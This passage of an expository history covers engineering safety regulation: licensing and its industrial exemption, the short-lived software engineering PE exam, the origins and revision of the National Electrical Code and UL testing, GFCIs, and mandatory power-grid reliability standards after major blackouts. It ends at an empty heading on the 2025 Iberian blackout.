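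These arguments are weaker where a company builds something large and unusual that can harm many people at once. NSPE points to the Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Because of the exemption, the law did not require licensed engineers there. An offshore well resembles a bridge more than a car, since each one is different and fully testing its worst failure would cause a disaster. NSPE wants states to phase out the exemption, so that a licensed engineer is in charge of any engineering work that could affect public safety. Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* adds that engineering societies promise to put the public first while accepting laws that leave much of the riskiest work unlicensed.

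NSPE's examples do not show that licences would have prevented the accidents. NSPE also cites the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, as a case of non-engineers overruling engineering judgment. But the vice-president who reversed the rocket company's advice against launching was himself an engineer, whose colleagues had told him to think like a manager. A licence would not have added to his knowledge, though it might have given him a stronger reason to refuse, because he could have lost it.

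### Does licensing protect the public or the profession?

Supporters of licensing argue that clients cannot judge an engineer's calculations and that the people who cross a bridge had no part in choosing its engineer. Critics, mostly economists, argue that licensing benefits the people who already hold licences. Members of the profession usually write the entry requirements, and they can charge more if fewer people qualify.

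The history of engineering licences offers some support for both explanations. David Steinman, the bridge designer who founded NSPE, argued that registration laws were necessary both for public safety and "for the protection of the good name of the profession". In a 1932 speech he complained that other professions had done more than engineers to secure legal recognition. NSPE dealt with engineers' pay as well as ethics, and published a salary survey in its early years.

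Some rules fit either explanation. In 1923 Illinois refused to join an agreement under which states would recognise each other's licences, because its law required every applicant to take a written exam and the agreement did not. The refusal kept out engineers who had never passed a written exam, but it also protected Illinois engineers from competitors.

The industrial exemption leaves about 70% of engineers free to work without a licence, so licensing has not limited entry very effectively. Restricting entry is therefore unlikely to be its whole purpose, although licensing could still raise prices for the work it covers, such as consulting and public construction. The exemption does not fit the aim of public protection well either, because it depends on who employs the engineer and not on how dangerous the work is. It looks more like a compromise between engineers who wanted recognition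 and large employers who did not want the state deciding whom they could hire.

Comparing safety with and without licences would give better evidence, but little of it exists for engineers. Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2014) studied how licensing affects the labour market for civil, electrical and industrial engineers, which cannot show whether fewer structures fail. Serious failures are also rare, so any effect of licensing is hard to detect. If a state had two deadly structural failures a decade and licensing prevented a quarter of them, the expected number would fall from 2 to 1.5, a change nobody could distinguish from luck. The effect would be easier to detect across 48 states, where the number would fall from 96 to 72. Because the states passed their laws in different years, a researcher could compare those that already had licensing with those that did not. No such study of engineers seems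 to exist. It would need failure records from the 1910s onwards and some way to separate the effect of licences from that of the better codes and materials introduced in the same decades.

Research on other occupations gives mixed results:

| Occupation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dentists | Teeth of 464 Air Force recruits from states with strict and lenient licensing | No better dental health under strict rules, but higher prices |
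| Midwives | Maternal deaths in American states and cities before and after they required licences, 1900–1940 | About 7% fewer deaths |
| Home repair and improvement | Customers' choices and ratings on an online platform | Stricter rules went with higher prices but no greater satisfaction |

Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle published the dental study in 2000. Recruits made good subjects because the Air Force examined all of them, including those who rarely saw a dentist. The midwifery study, by Mark Anderson and colleagues, is the most relevant to safety because it counted deaths. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only 2 of the 12 studies it examined.

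The dental and midwifery results may not conflict. The dental study compared strict licences with lenient ones, while the midwifery study compared having a licence with not having one. Excluding untrained people could save lives even if making a hard examination harder does not. If engineering works the same way, the laws of 1907 to 1947 may have done some good by removing the notaries and impostors, and later tightening of the requirements may have done much less. But a midwife attends hundreds of births, many of them risky, and a bridge designer may never see a failure, so the comparison is weak evidence about engineers.

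### Texas, the ACM and the software examination

In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. Its board initially accepted experienced applicants without an examination but ended that route in 2006. For the next seven years, candidates had to pass an examination in another branch of engineering.

The Texas board had hoped for help from the two main American computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which were already working together to define what a software engineer should know. In 1999 the ACM's council declared that it opposed licensing. In 2000 the ACM withdrew from the joint committee because it thought the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing, while the IEEE Computer Society continued the work.

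The ACM's main objection was that nobody yet knew how to make software reliably safe. An examination can test only what a field has agreed on, and the ACM did not think that passing one would show that a person could write dependable software, so licensing would lead the public to trust licence holders more than it should. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, specialists in safety-critical software who advised the ACM, also doubted that one examination could suit people working on software as different as aircraft controls and banking.

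Steel behaves more predictably than software, so a few tests of a bridge can cover many cases. A sound bridge that carries a 100-ton train will normally carry a 50-ton one, but a program that works correctly when someone enters 100 may fail at 50. Testing every case is usually impossible. If a program takes just two whole numbers, each stored in 32 binary digits, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, and a computer checking a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years. Software also has no equivalent of a factor of safety that a designer can increase to cover unknown errors.

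The ACM also thought the licensing system did not suit software. States had designed it around civil engineers, who often work as consultants and submit drawings to an authority. Most programmers worked for companies that the industrial exemption covered. Every candidate also had to pass the general examination in engineering fundamentals, including subjects that few computer science degrees taught. The ACM feared that the examination would exclude many of the best software engineers.

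David Parnas, a leading software researcher then teaching in Canada, disagreed. He argued that software engineering had a core of established knowledge that every practitioner should learn, and that a licence in any field shows only minimum competence. A licensed civil engineer can still design a bad bridge. The history of bridges partly supports him. States began licensing engineers more than thirty years before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, when nobody designed suspension bridges to resist flutter. The licences still excluded people who could not do the calculations that engineers did understand.

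But the analogy has limits. By 1907 bridge engineers had published loads and permitted stresses, so one engineer could check another's strain sheet, and an examiner could ask a candidate to size a bar and know whether the answer was right. The ACM doubted whether the software knowledge an examiner could test this way had much to do with preventing serious failures. Neither side had data on whether people who knew the proposed core wrote safer programs.

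The supporters went ahead without the ACM. NSPE, the Texas board, IEEE-USA and the IEEE Computer Society formed a consortium, and ten state boards wrote letters backing a national exam, as C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports. The first candidates took the exam in 2013.

Few others followed. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) gives the number of first-time candidates for the examinations held once a year, with the software figure from April 2017:

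| Branch | First-time candidates |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software | 15 |

The national council, NCEES, reviews any examination that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. At 15 a year, the software examination would have had about 30 over two sittings. In its first five years, 81 people sat it, an average of 16 a year in a country with more than a million software developers. In 2018, when only 19 people had registered for that year's sitting, NCEES announced that the April 2019 examination would be the last.

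Tim Miller, who ran the council's examinations, gave NSPE two explanations. Few people with software degrees were taking the fundamentals examination, so few could go on to the second one. It was also hard to persuade anyone to take a software examination if state boards did not regulate software work. IEEE-USA InSight also called the fundamentals examination an obstacle, because many competent software engineers had backgrounds that did not prepare them for it.

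These explanations support the ACM's practical objections to the industrial exemption and the general examination. Its argument about knowledge remains unsettled, because too few people took part for anyone to compare the software of licensed and unlicensed engineers. Ten boards had supported creating the examination, but this did not oblige them to require the licence for any particular work, such as writing the software in a medical device. A software engineer who wants a licence can still take the computer engineering examination, which includes some questions on software design and quality assurance.

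## Electrical wiring: how insurers and industry wrote a national code

The ACM opposed licensing software engineers partly because nobody yet knew how to make software reliably safe. Fire insurers wrote rules for electric wiring without waiting for comparable knowledge. In 1896, Pierce and Richardson admitted in *The National Electrical Code*, a guide for insurance inspectors, that "we do not know what electricity is". Insurers had by then been issuing wiring rules for about fifteen years.

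Textile mills were among the first buildings with electric light. The Willimantic Linen Company in Connecticut tried arc lamps in one of its thread mills in 1879, according to Beardsley's *The Bright Lights of Willimantic* (2007). An arc lamp makes light by driving a current across a gap between two carbon rods, and hot bits of carbon could fall into the cotton lint below. Histories of the period often repeat that New England's mill insurers counted 23 fires in 65 electrically lit mills within about six months.

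The New York Board of Fire Underwriters had wiring rules by January 1882. In a bulletin that month, the Edison Electric Light Co, which sold enclosed incandescent lamps, complained that arc-light fires had "somewhat prejudiced insurance people" against its system too. The company expected New York's rules to become national, but local boards and mutual insurers wrote their own. The Boston Fire Underwriters Union, for example, adopted one set jointly with two mutual companies. Like the boiler insurers, these groups could refuse to cover an owner who ignored their rules, but a contractor working in two cities might face different rules for the same wire.

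### The conference of March 1896

On 18 and 19 March 1896, about two dozen men met at ASME's hall in New York to agree on one code. The minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules list delegates from insurers, electric light companies, street railways, telegraph and telephone companies, General Electric, Westinghouse, and associations of architects, engineers and fire chiefs. Nobody represented the men who installed the wires. The organisers had printed three American codes and two English ones side by side. The chairman said that five separate bureaus were judging electrical work in New York City alone.

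The electric light companies had tried this before. In August 1890 their association met representatives of fourteen insurance organisations at Cape May, New Jersey, and formed a joint bureau. A committee of the bureau wrote a code, which many insurers adopted, but the bureau's president, an insurance man, never called another meeting. Insurers kept amending the rules by themselves. William Brophy, speaking for the light companies, complained that electrical interests had been "excluded from any participation". William McDevitt, a Philadelphia insurance inspector, confirmed his account. He had suggested inviting the light companies to the inspectors' association, and some members had objected.

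The companies had a commercial reason to want a permanent body. The president of their association said power stations were often told to throw out large stocks of material because a rule had changed.

Alfred Stone, an architect, questioned whether manufacturers should take part at all, and pointed out that Westinghouse was present while its competitor Western Electric was not. A committee proposed letting manufacturers attend and speak at future meetings but not vote on rules. General Electric's delegate sat on that committee and signed its report. He may have calculated that buyers would trust the rules more if the companies selling the equipment had not voted for them.

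The delegates also disagreed about what sort of document to write. W. J. Jenks, who had worked on the 1890 code, wanted a short list of insurance rules, each beginning "Thou shalt not", instead of an "educational pamphlet" on how to wire a building. A prohibition is easy to check and leaves the method to the builder. But short rules caused trouble when local inspectors read them literally. A delegate from St. Louis said that inspectors had insisted on glass or porcelain tubes where wires passed through brewery walls, although brewery workers kept breaking them and iron pipe would have lasted.

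### How hot may a wire get?

The longest technical arguments were about how much current a wire of a given thickness should be allowed to carry, which affected both fire risk and cost. Current heats a wire, and a thicker wire stays cooler but uses more copper. For the thickest numbered gauge, two of the existing codes allowed 175 amperes and the insurers' national board allowed 218.

Arthur Kennelly, whose measurements were the basis for the lower figure, proposed basing the limit on temperature. He considered a wire safe from fire if a person could keep a hand closed around it, which is possible up to about 122°F. In a room at 86°F, the current could therefore warm the wire by 36°F, twice the 18°F that the stricter codes allowed. Heating grows roughly with the square of the current, so doubling the permitted rise lets the wire carry about 1.4 times as much current. Kennelly estimated roughly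 50% more. The stricter rule thus had a safety factor of 1.4 or 1.5 against a wire becoming too hot to hold. General Electric's delegate objected that customers did not want to buy more copper than they needed. Charles Scott of Westinghouse added that wires could safely carry more current if the fuses protecting them were reliable.

Stone asked whether the heat might also damage the insulation. Kennelly knew of no danger below the temperature a hand could bear. The code that came out of the conference was more cautious. For the same gauge of wire, it allowed 210 amperes with rubber insulation but 312 with a weatherproof covering. The stated reason for the lower limit was that heat gradually spoils rubber.

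The delegates treated danger to life as less urgent. An insurer paid when a building burned, but not when a policyholder's employee died from a shock. One topic the delegates discussed was *bus bars*, the thick metal bars that collect current in a power station, which were usually bare. Brophy's department in Boston was legally responsible for deaths as well as fires, and he would not allow bare bars at high voltage. William Merrill, representing the insurers' national board, replied that 80% of the country's plants had them and would be hard to change, and the new code continued to allow them.

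### The code of 1897

A committee of seven, none of them from a manufacturer, worked on the rules after the meeting. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* appeared in 1897 with the unanimous recommendation of delegates from nine associations. The associations' members still had to approve it, and it was binding only where an insurer, a contract or a city required it. A Pittsburgh official had told the conference that he did not want rules on the basis of "Please, will you", and that city ordinances would have to back them up.

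Pierce and Richardson explain that electrical safety mostly means keeping the current in its proper path, which is why so much of the code is about insulation. But the 1897 edition required installers to treat every wire as bare, however well insulated. A wire through a wall had to run inside a fireproof, non-absorbent tube as long as the hole, so that the current could not reach damp wood if the rubber insulation failed.

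Another rule required installers to make every joint mechanically and electrically sound before soldering it to prevent corrosion. A poor joint resists the current and heats up, and solder melts easily, so a joint held together by solder alone could come apart when it overheated.

Some hazards had little to do with electricity. The code advised leaving 10 or 12 inches between a switchboard and the floor, and 18 to 24 inches between it and the ceiling. The gaps kept a switchboard fire from spreading and avoided creating a half-hidden space where workers would store rubbish and oily rags. Merrill told the conference that such spaces had already caused fires. Oily waste had to go into metal cans with three-inch legs and self-closing lids, and the cans had to be emptied every day.

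The advice on clearance around the switchboard appeared in small type beneath the rule, as did many of the code's explanations. Jenks had therefore won only part of his argument. The main text consisted of short commands, but the notes contained much of the instruction he had wanted to leave out.

### Merrill's laboratory

The code repeatedly required installers to use an "approved" wire, fuse or fitting. Somebody had to decide which products to approve, and Merrill had set up a laboratory to do it.

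William Henry Merrill was an electrical engineer who inspected buildings for Boston insurers and had failed to interest them in testing products. In 1893 insurers sent him to the Chicago world's fair, where miles of new wiring ran through buildings of plaster and jute, a plant fibre that burns easily. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, says the insurers had considered refusing to cover the fair and wrote the policies at least partly because of his inspections. The next year he opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire patrol station with two employees and $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, in 1901.

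A wiring code and a product test cover different mistakes. The code governs what an electrician does in a particular building, such as the thickness of the wire behind a wall. The laboratory tests a sample of a product under heat, overload and rough use, and if it passes, adds the product to a published list, which is called *listing*. A well-wired house can still burn down because the contacts inside a switch overheat, which an electrician cannot detect by looking at the switch. A lamp cord that passed every test can also start a fire if someone nails it under a carpet. Listing saves local inspectors from having to judge every new device. Manufacturers know from the code how people should install a device, so the laboratory knows which conditions to test.

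Buyers soon asked for both the code and approved fittings. In 1899 the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies advised mill owners to put two clauses in every contract for electrical work, one requiring the work to follow the National Electrical Code and the other requiring fittings from the insurers' latest approved list.

A manufacturer could submit a good sample and then sell something cheaper, so in 1906 UL began supplying labels for individual products and sending inspectors to the factories that made them. By the 1920s it was issuing 50 million labels a month. In 1916 about half of the products it tested failed. Manufacturers paid for the tests whether their products passed or failed, which removes the most direct incentive to approve everything, but a laboratory still depends on repeat business from the companies it judges. The pressure to approve products may be greater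 now, because US workplace regulators recognise competing laboratories and a manufacturer can choose among them.

UL's first official test, on 24 March 1894, shows another limit of product testing. Merrill examined an asbestos paper and correctly reported that it was fireproof, as its maker claimed, but absorbed moisture and did not insulate. UL acknowledges in its history that its work and that of other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, before anyone in the field was testing the fibres' effects on the lungs.

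### How the code changes every three years

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) took over the code in 1911 and now revises it every three years. The process has several stages:

1. Anyone may propose a change, whether or not they belong to the NFPA, by sending the exact wording and a reason. Recent editions have drawn roughly 4,000 proposals.
2. Some eighteen volunteer panels, each responsible for certain parts of the code, consider the proposals and answer each one. A change needs a simple majority at the panel's meeting and then two-thirds in a written ballot.
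3. The NFPA publishes the resulting first draft, and the public can comment on it.
4. The panels consider the comments and vote again by the same rules to produce a second draft. A separate committee looks for contradictions between panels.
5. Anyone who took part and is still unhappy can give notice of a motion to change the draft. NFPA members vote on these motions at an annual meeting.
6. A standards council hears appeals and issues the new edition.

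No category of interest, such as manufacturers, electricians' unions or inspectors, may hold more than a third of the votes on a panel, and a proposal needs two-thirds to pass. On a panel of 15, manufacturers could have at most 5 members. They would need 5 allies to reach the 10 votes required to pass a change, but only one ally to block one. The two-thirds rule therefore favors keeping the existing text more than it favors any one group.

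Some states adopt a new edition within a year, while others skip editions. Many delete or soften requirements that home builders consider too expensive. Identical houses on opposite sides of a state line may therefore have to meet editions of the code written six or nine years apart. The code does not cover the utility's own network, which has separate standards.

### The ground-fault interrupter

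For decades the code did more to prevent fires than shocks. A fuse cannot protect a person from shock, because it takes far less current to stop a heart than to overheat a wire. Suppose someone with wet hands touches a live 120-volt part of a faulty drill while standing on damp ground, and their body's resistance is 1,000 ohms. The current is 120 / 1,000 = 0.12 amperes. A 15-ampere fuse would not blow, because it is rated to carry 125 times that current.

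Charles Dalziel, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, had spent years studying how much current people can survive. Largely from experiments on animals, he estimated the limit for nearly all adults weighing 50 kilograms:

I = 116 / √t

Here I is the current in milliamperes and t is its duration in seconds. A longer shock is dangerous at a lower current. At 120 milliamperes, the limit is (116 / 120)², or about 0.93 seconds.

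In 1961 Dalziel invented a device that could disconnect the circuit sooner, the *ground-fault circuit interrupter* (GFCI). Both wires of a circuit pass through a small magnetic ring. Normally the current going out equals the current coming back, and their magnetic effects cancel. If some of the current is leaking to the ground, perhaps through a person, the two no longer match, and the device opens the circuit. It does this when the difference reaches about 5 milliamperes. UL's product standard sets the longest time it may take:

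T = (20 / I)^1.43

For the person holding the drill, that is (20 / 120)^1.43, or 0.08 seconds, less than a tenth of Dalziel's limit. The device does not help someone who touches both wires but not the ground, because the current through the body returns by its normal path.

The panels introduced the requirement one wet place at a time:

| Required from | Place |
|---|---|
| 1968 | Underwater lights in swimming pools |
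| 1973 | Outdoor sockets at homes |
| 1975 | Bathrooms |
| 1978 | Garages |
| 1987 | Kitchens |
| 1990 | Crawl spaces and unfinished basements |

This gave manufacturers time to make the devices cheaper and less likely to switch off for no reason. It also meant that a kitchen built in 1980 had no protection, although the danger of using a toaster beside a sink was already known. Existing homes were exempt, but later editions required protection when somebody replaced an old socket in one of the listed places.

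American deaths from electric current fell from more than 1,000 a year in the mid-1970s to roughly 400 around 2000, while the population grew by about 30%. GFCIs cannot explain the whole decline. The totals include workers who touched overhead power lines, which GFCIs do not protect against. In the same period, manufacturers gave power tools plastic cases and a second layer of insulation, and UL changed its standard for hair dryers, which had been killing people in bathtubs. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission once estimated that GFCIs in every home would prevent more than two-thirds of the roughly 300 electrocutions that still happened in and around homes each year. That estimate is an engineering judgment about the remaining deaths and does not measure lives already saved, but a large effect is plausible because GFCIs act so directly on the cause of death. A better test would compare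 deaths in homes built just before and just after each requirement.

### Who controls the text?

Each extension of the GFCI rule also increased sales of GFCIs, and manufacturers now vote on the panels that decide whether to extend it. The usual defence of this arrangement is that manufacturers know more than anyone else about what a device can do and how it fails. The delegates of 1896 acknowledged that expertise when they let manufacturers speak.

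The best-documented abuse occurred outside the panels. It concerned conduit, the tubing that holds wires. At the 1896 conference, Stone had complained that insurers' conduit rules tied his clients to "two or three patented articles", and several delegates argued for plain iron pipe. By 1980 steel conduit was the established product, and a panel had approved a plastic competitor. The largest maker of steel conduit and its allies spent more than $100,000 to get 230 people to join the NFPA and vote at its annual meeting. The meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. The NFPA's board found that the steel companies had circumvented its rules but not broken them, and let the vote stand.

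A plastic conduit maker sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as protected lobbying of government, even though many governments routinely adopt the code. The judgment gives companies a strong reason not to pack a meeting, but it does little about subtler influence. For example, an employer can pay for an expert to attend meetings for years, which a tenants' group cannot afford to do.

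People also dispute who should own the code's text. Like ASME, the NFPA holds the copyright in its code and sells it, though people can read it for free on the NFPA's website. Standards bodies say that without the sales, taxpayers would have to fund the work. Critics reply that nobody should need a private body's permission to copy the law. The NFPA and other standards bodies sued the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org for posting their standards online. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*, a federal appeals court in Washington held that noncommercial posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use, which copyright law permits.

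In a newer case, UpCodes, a company that makes money from such postings, put ten steel and aluminium standards belonging to the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM) on its website without a licence in April 2024, LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026) reports. The standards had become law indirectly, because Philadelphia and many other places adopted a private model building code that refers to them. On 7 April 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit refused to order UpCodes to remove them while the case continues, because its use was probably fair. The court thought the public benefited from access to the law and that the harm to ASTM's sales was likely to be limited, according to Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit* (2026).

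The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the court relied too much on the two organisations' lofty statements of purpose. The Alliance, which speaks for copyright owners, says the law requires a more precise comparison of how each uses the text. The objection is reasonable, since a builder might read either copy to find out which steel to buy. But the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) notes that ASTM has since updated nine of the ten standards, while UpCodes still shows the versions that the 2018 building code cites. Engineers who want the current versions still have a reason to pay ASTM. The effect on sales would probably be greater if states adopted each new edition promptly, because the free legal text would then also be current.

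## The power grid: from voluntary to mandatory reliability standards

The National Electrical Code does not cover utilities' own networks, where one wrong setting or overgrown tree can cut power to millions of people, including customers of companies that made no mistake. After a blackout in 1965, American utilities founded a council to write voluntary standards for these networks. Congress made the standards mandatory after a larger blackout in 2003.

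### How one failure spreads

A grid stores little electricity, so generators have to produce power at the moment customers use it. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 60 cycles a second (50 in Europe). If the frequency falls too low, automatic devices disconnect generators to protect them from damage, which makes the shortage worse. Operators can stop the decline by cutting off some customers, which is called *shedding load*.

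Power divides among all available paths, and operators generally cannot choose which line it takes. When a line fails, its load moves immediately to the others. Suppose three equal lines supply a city with 1,200 megawatts, and each can safely carry 500. Each line carries 400 megawatts. If one fails, the other two have to carry 600 each, and they may fail too.

Grid operators therefore follow the *N-1 criterion*, which requires the grid to survive the loss of its most important line or generator. In this example, the criterion limits the three lines to 1,000 megawatts in total. After one fails, the other two carry 500 each, but losing a second would put all 1,000 on the last line. The rules in force in 2003 gave operators 30 minutes to prepare for that next failure, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). In this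 example, they would have to cut the total flow to 500 megawatts. The spare capacity works like a bridge's factor of safety, except that operators have to restore it after every failure.

### The relay at Niagara

Five lines carried power from the Beck hydroelectric station at Niagara towards Toronto. Each had *relays*, devices that detect trouble on a line and open a switch to disconnect it. In 1956 the equipment failed to disconnect a faulty line, and in 1963 engineers set the backup relays to act at about 375 megawatts. Hackaday's *The Great Northeast Blackout Of 1965* (2025) describes this setting as well above the load they expected at the time, but it was also well below what the line could carry. A.D. Little (1977) explains that engineers set it this low to coordinate the relay with other protective equipment.

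On 9 November 1965, growing demand pushed the load on one line up to its relay's setting, and the relay disconnected the line even though nothing was wrong with it. If the five lines had been sharing the load equally, each of the other four now had to carry about 470 megawatts. All four disconnected within 2.5 seconds. The power they had been carrying surged into New York State, and the resulting failures cut off 30 million people for up to 13 hours. The Task Force notes that the operators did not know the relay's setting.

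President Lyndon Johnson wanted power systems that would make such failures "not only improbable but impossible" (The American Presidency Project). The federal government had little power to bring this about. Joseph Swidler, chairman of the Federal Power Commission, told The Harvard Crimson that the commission had "only limited powers at best" and could not order basic additions to the grid (*Swidler Says FPC Unable to Overhaul*, 1965).

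In June 1967 another failure blacked out part of the mid-Atlantic region, and Swidler's successor described it to a Senate committee the next day (U.S. Senate, 1967). The commission asked Congress that year for authority over reliability, but Congress did not grant it. In June 1968 utilities founded their own voluntary body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

### Thirty-five years of voluntary standards

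NERC relied on peer pressure and on utilities' shared interest in avoiding blackouts, since a failure at one utility could black out another's customers. But a utility that trimmed fewer trees kept all the savings, while other companies' customers bore part of the risk.

Large blackouts continued. In 1977 lightning, equipment faults and a line sagging into a tree helped cut power to 9 million people in New York City. Federal officials recommended that each major utility examine itself and report to its regional reliability council, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which replaced the Federal Power Commission that year. In August 1996 lines in the north-west sagged into untrimmed trees, and 7.5 million people across the West lost power. The grid had been insecure for over an hour before the blackout without operators knowing. The western utilities' council started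 a compliance programme in 1997, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11*. Investigators of earlier blackouts had recommended closer attention to trees, but the Task Force found that utilities in at least some areas had not adequately followed such recommendations.

### August 2003

The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. A large generator near Cleveland shut down at 1:31 p.m. on 14 August, leaving the area more dependent on power from elsewhere. At 3:05 p.m., the grid there could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures.

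At about 2:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software froze while processing an event. The control room's screens kept showing data, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The server running the software failed at 2:41. A backup server took over the frozen program and failed 13 minutes later. The computer staff restarted the first server at 3:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

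Three major lines then failed in 36 minutes. None was overloaded, but FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space beneath each one.

| Time of failure | Line | Load as a share of emergency limit | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:05 p.m. | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Tree |
| 3:32 p.m. | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Tree |
| 3:41 p.m. | Star–South Canton | 93% | Tree |
| 4:05 p.m. | Sammis–Star | Over 120% | Relay reacted to the overload |

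A tree-trimming crew was working three spans away when the second line failed. FirstEnergy had assumed that a wind of 6.3 feet per second would cool many of its lines. The wind in parts of the Akron area was 2 feet per second or less, so the lines would have been hotter and hung lower than calculated.

FirstEnergy's operators received several warnings. At 2:32 a neighbouring utility called to say that the Star–South Canton line had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been able to see the wider danger, but one of its analysts had switched off the automatic runs of its grid model to fix an error and forgotten to switch them back on before going to lunch.

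Smaller lines overloaded and failed as they took up the extra power. Investigators calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand before the Sammis–Star line failed. That was more than a fifth of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and the operators did not understand how serious the situation was. Relays on many other lines then responded to heavy flows as if they were short circuits and disconnected the lines. By 4:12 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power, some of them for four days. Estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

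### Why binding rules alone would not have been enough

NERC found seven violations of its policies by FirstEnergy and the regional coordinators but could not fine anyone. Companies did not even have to correct faults found in audits. The first of the Task Force's 46 recommendations was to make reliability standards mandatory. Congress was already considering the necessary provisions, and NERC supported them.

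But NERC had no standard for trees, so FirstEnergy would not have had to clear its lines even if NERC's existing rules had been binding. FirstEnergy trimmed trees on a five-year cycle, which was normal in the industry, but consultants for the inquiry concluded that this practice needed significant improvement. Some of NERC's existing rules, such as those on operator training and working without the main computer system, were too vague to enforce. The utilities that had to follow NERC's standards also voted on them and funded NERC through their dues, so they had little reason to make the standards strict.

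On 8 August 2005 the Energy Policy Act made reliability standards mandatory in the United States (Hydro-Québec, *Reliability News No. 4*). FERC approved the first 83 standards in March 2007 (NERC, *Milestones*, 2014). They became enforceable that June, with fines of up to $1 million a day (ElectricNet, *Mandatory Reliability Standards Enforceable For First Time Starting June 18*, 2007). One standard required owners of major lines to keep trees a minimum distance away.

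Teams of specialists, mainly from power companies, still draft the standards. Companies and other interested parties vote on each one in groups, and a weighted two-thirds majority has to approve it. NERC's board then adopts the standard, and FERC either approves it or sends it back. Under the law, FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject but cannot write one itself. Regional bodies carry out most audits and propose penalties, which FERC can review.

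### Texas, 2011 and 2021

No mandatory standard required power plants to prepare for cold weather when two winter storms hit Texas. On 2 February 2011, freezing weather disabled power plants across the state. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had to cut 4,000 megawatts of demand through rotating blackouts that affected about 3.2 million customers. FERC and NERC investigated, and that August they recommended that plant owners insulate and heat exposed pipes and instruments, put up windbreaks and prepare a plan for each winter. Texas regulators had given similar advice after a freeze in 1989, but many owners had not kept following it.

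NERC followed the 2011 recommendations with a voluntary guideline. ERCOT visited some plants each year to check their preparations but could not order improvements. A longer and colder storm reached Texas in February 2021. The second FERC and NERC inquiry found that 26 generating units in the ERCOT area still had no winter plan, and many others had plans that did not work. Across Texas and neighbouring regions, 81% of the generator failures caused by freezing happened at temperatures that the owners had said their units could withstand.

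ERCOT's operators, unlike FirstEnergy's, cut off customers in time to keep the grid from collapsing, shedding 20,000 megawatts at the peak. The frequency stayed below 59.4 cycles a second for more than four minutes; after nine minutes, generators could have begun to disconnect automatically, and the whole grid might have failed. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for several days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Some of the cuts stopped equipment that supplied gas to power plants, because its owners had not registered it as critical.

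In June 2021 Texas passed a law requiring power plants to prepare for winter, with fines of up to $1 million a day. NERC's first mandatory standard on winter preparation took effect in April 2023, twelve years after the original recommendations.

Another severe storm in December 2022 provided a rough comparison. Texas, which by then had binding winter rules, kept the power on. Utilities in the south-east, where the federal winter standard was not yet in force, cut off up to 5,400 megawatts of customer demand. The Texas rules may have contributed to the difference, but the 2022 storm was much shorter in Texas than the 2021 storm, so it tested the plants less severely.

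### Have mandatory standards reduced blackouts?

Large blackouts are too rare nationally to show whether the standards worked. The Task Force describes seven in North America over about 38 years, including the one in 2003, with a little over six years between them on average. At that rate, about three would have occurred in the 19 years after standards became enforceable. There were at least two comparable cascades, in Florida in 2008 and around San Diego in 2011. If blackouts occur at random, there would be two or fewer about 40% of the time even if the standards had no effect. A better test would be to count the power lines lost to overgrown trees each year, because these outages are more common and one standard deals with them directly.

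The San Diego blackout shows that utilities may not follow a rule even when it is binding. A single line failed in Arizona, and 11 minutes later about 2.7 million customers had no power. FERC and NERC found that several utilities had not prepared for the loss of the line and could not see enough of their neighbours' networks. These were much the same faults as in Ohio eight years earlier, although the N-1 criterion was now mandatory.

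Critics of mandatory standards also worry that engineers will spend their time proving compliance instead of improving the grid. The Task Force itself had called many NERC standards "administrative and technical rather than results-oriented". NERC and FERC later conceded part of this objection in effect. NERC began handling minor violations without penalties in 2011, and in 2013 FERC approved removing 34 requirements that did little for reliability.

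But clear rules can also make it easier to use judgment. An operator who sheds load cuts power to thousands of people to prevent a collapse that may not happen, and it is hard to prove afterwards that it would have. The Task Force therefore recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to shed load, but they had no automatic system to do it if they hesitated.

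### The Iberian blackout of 2025

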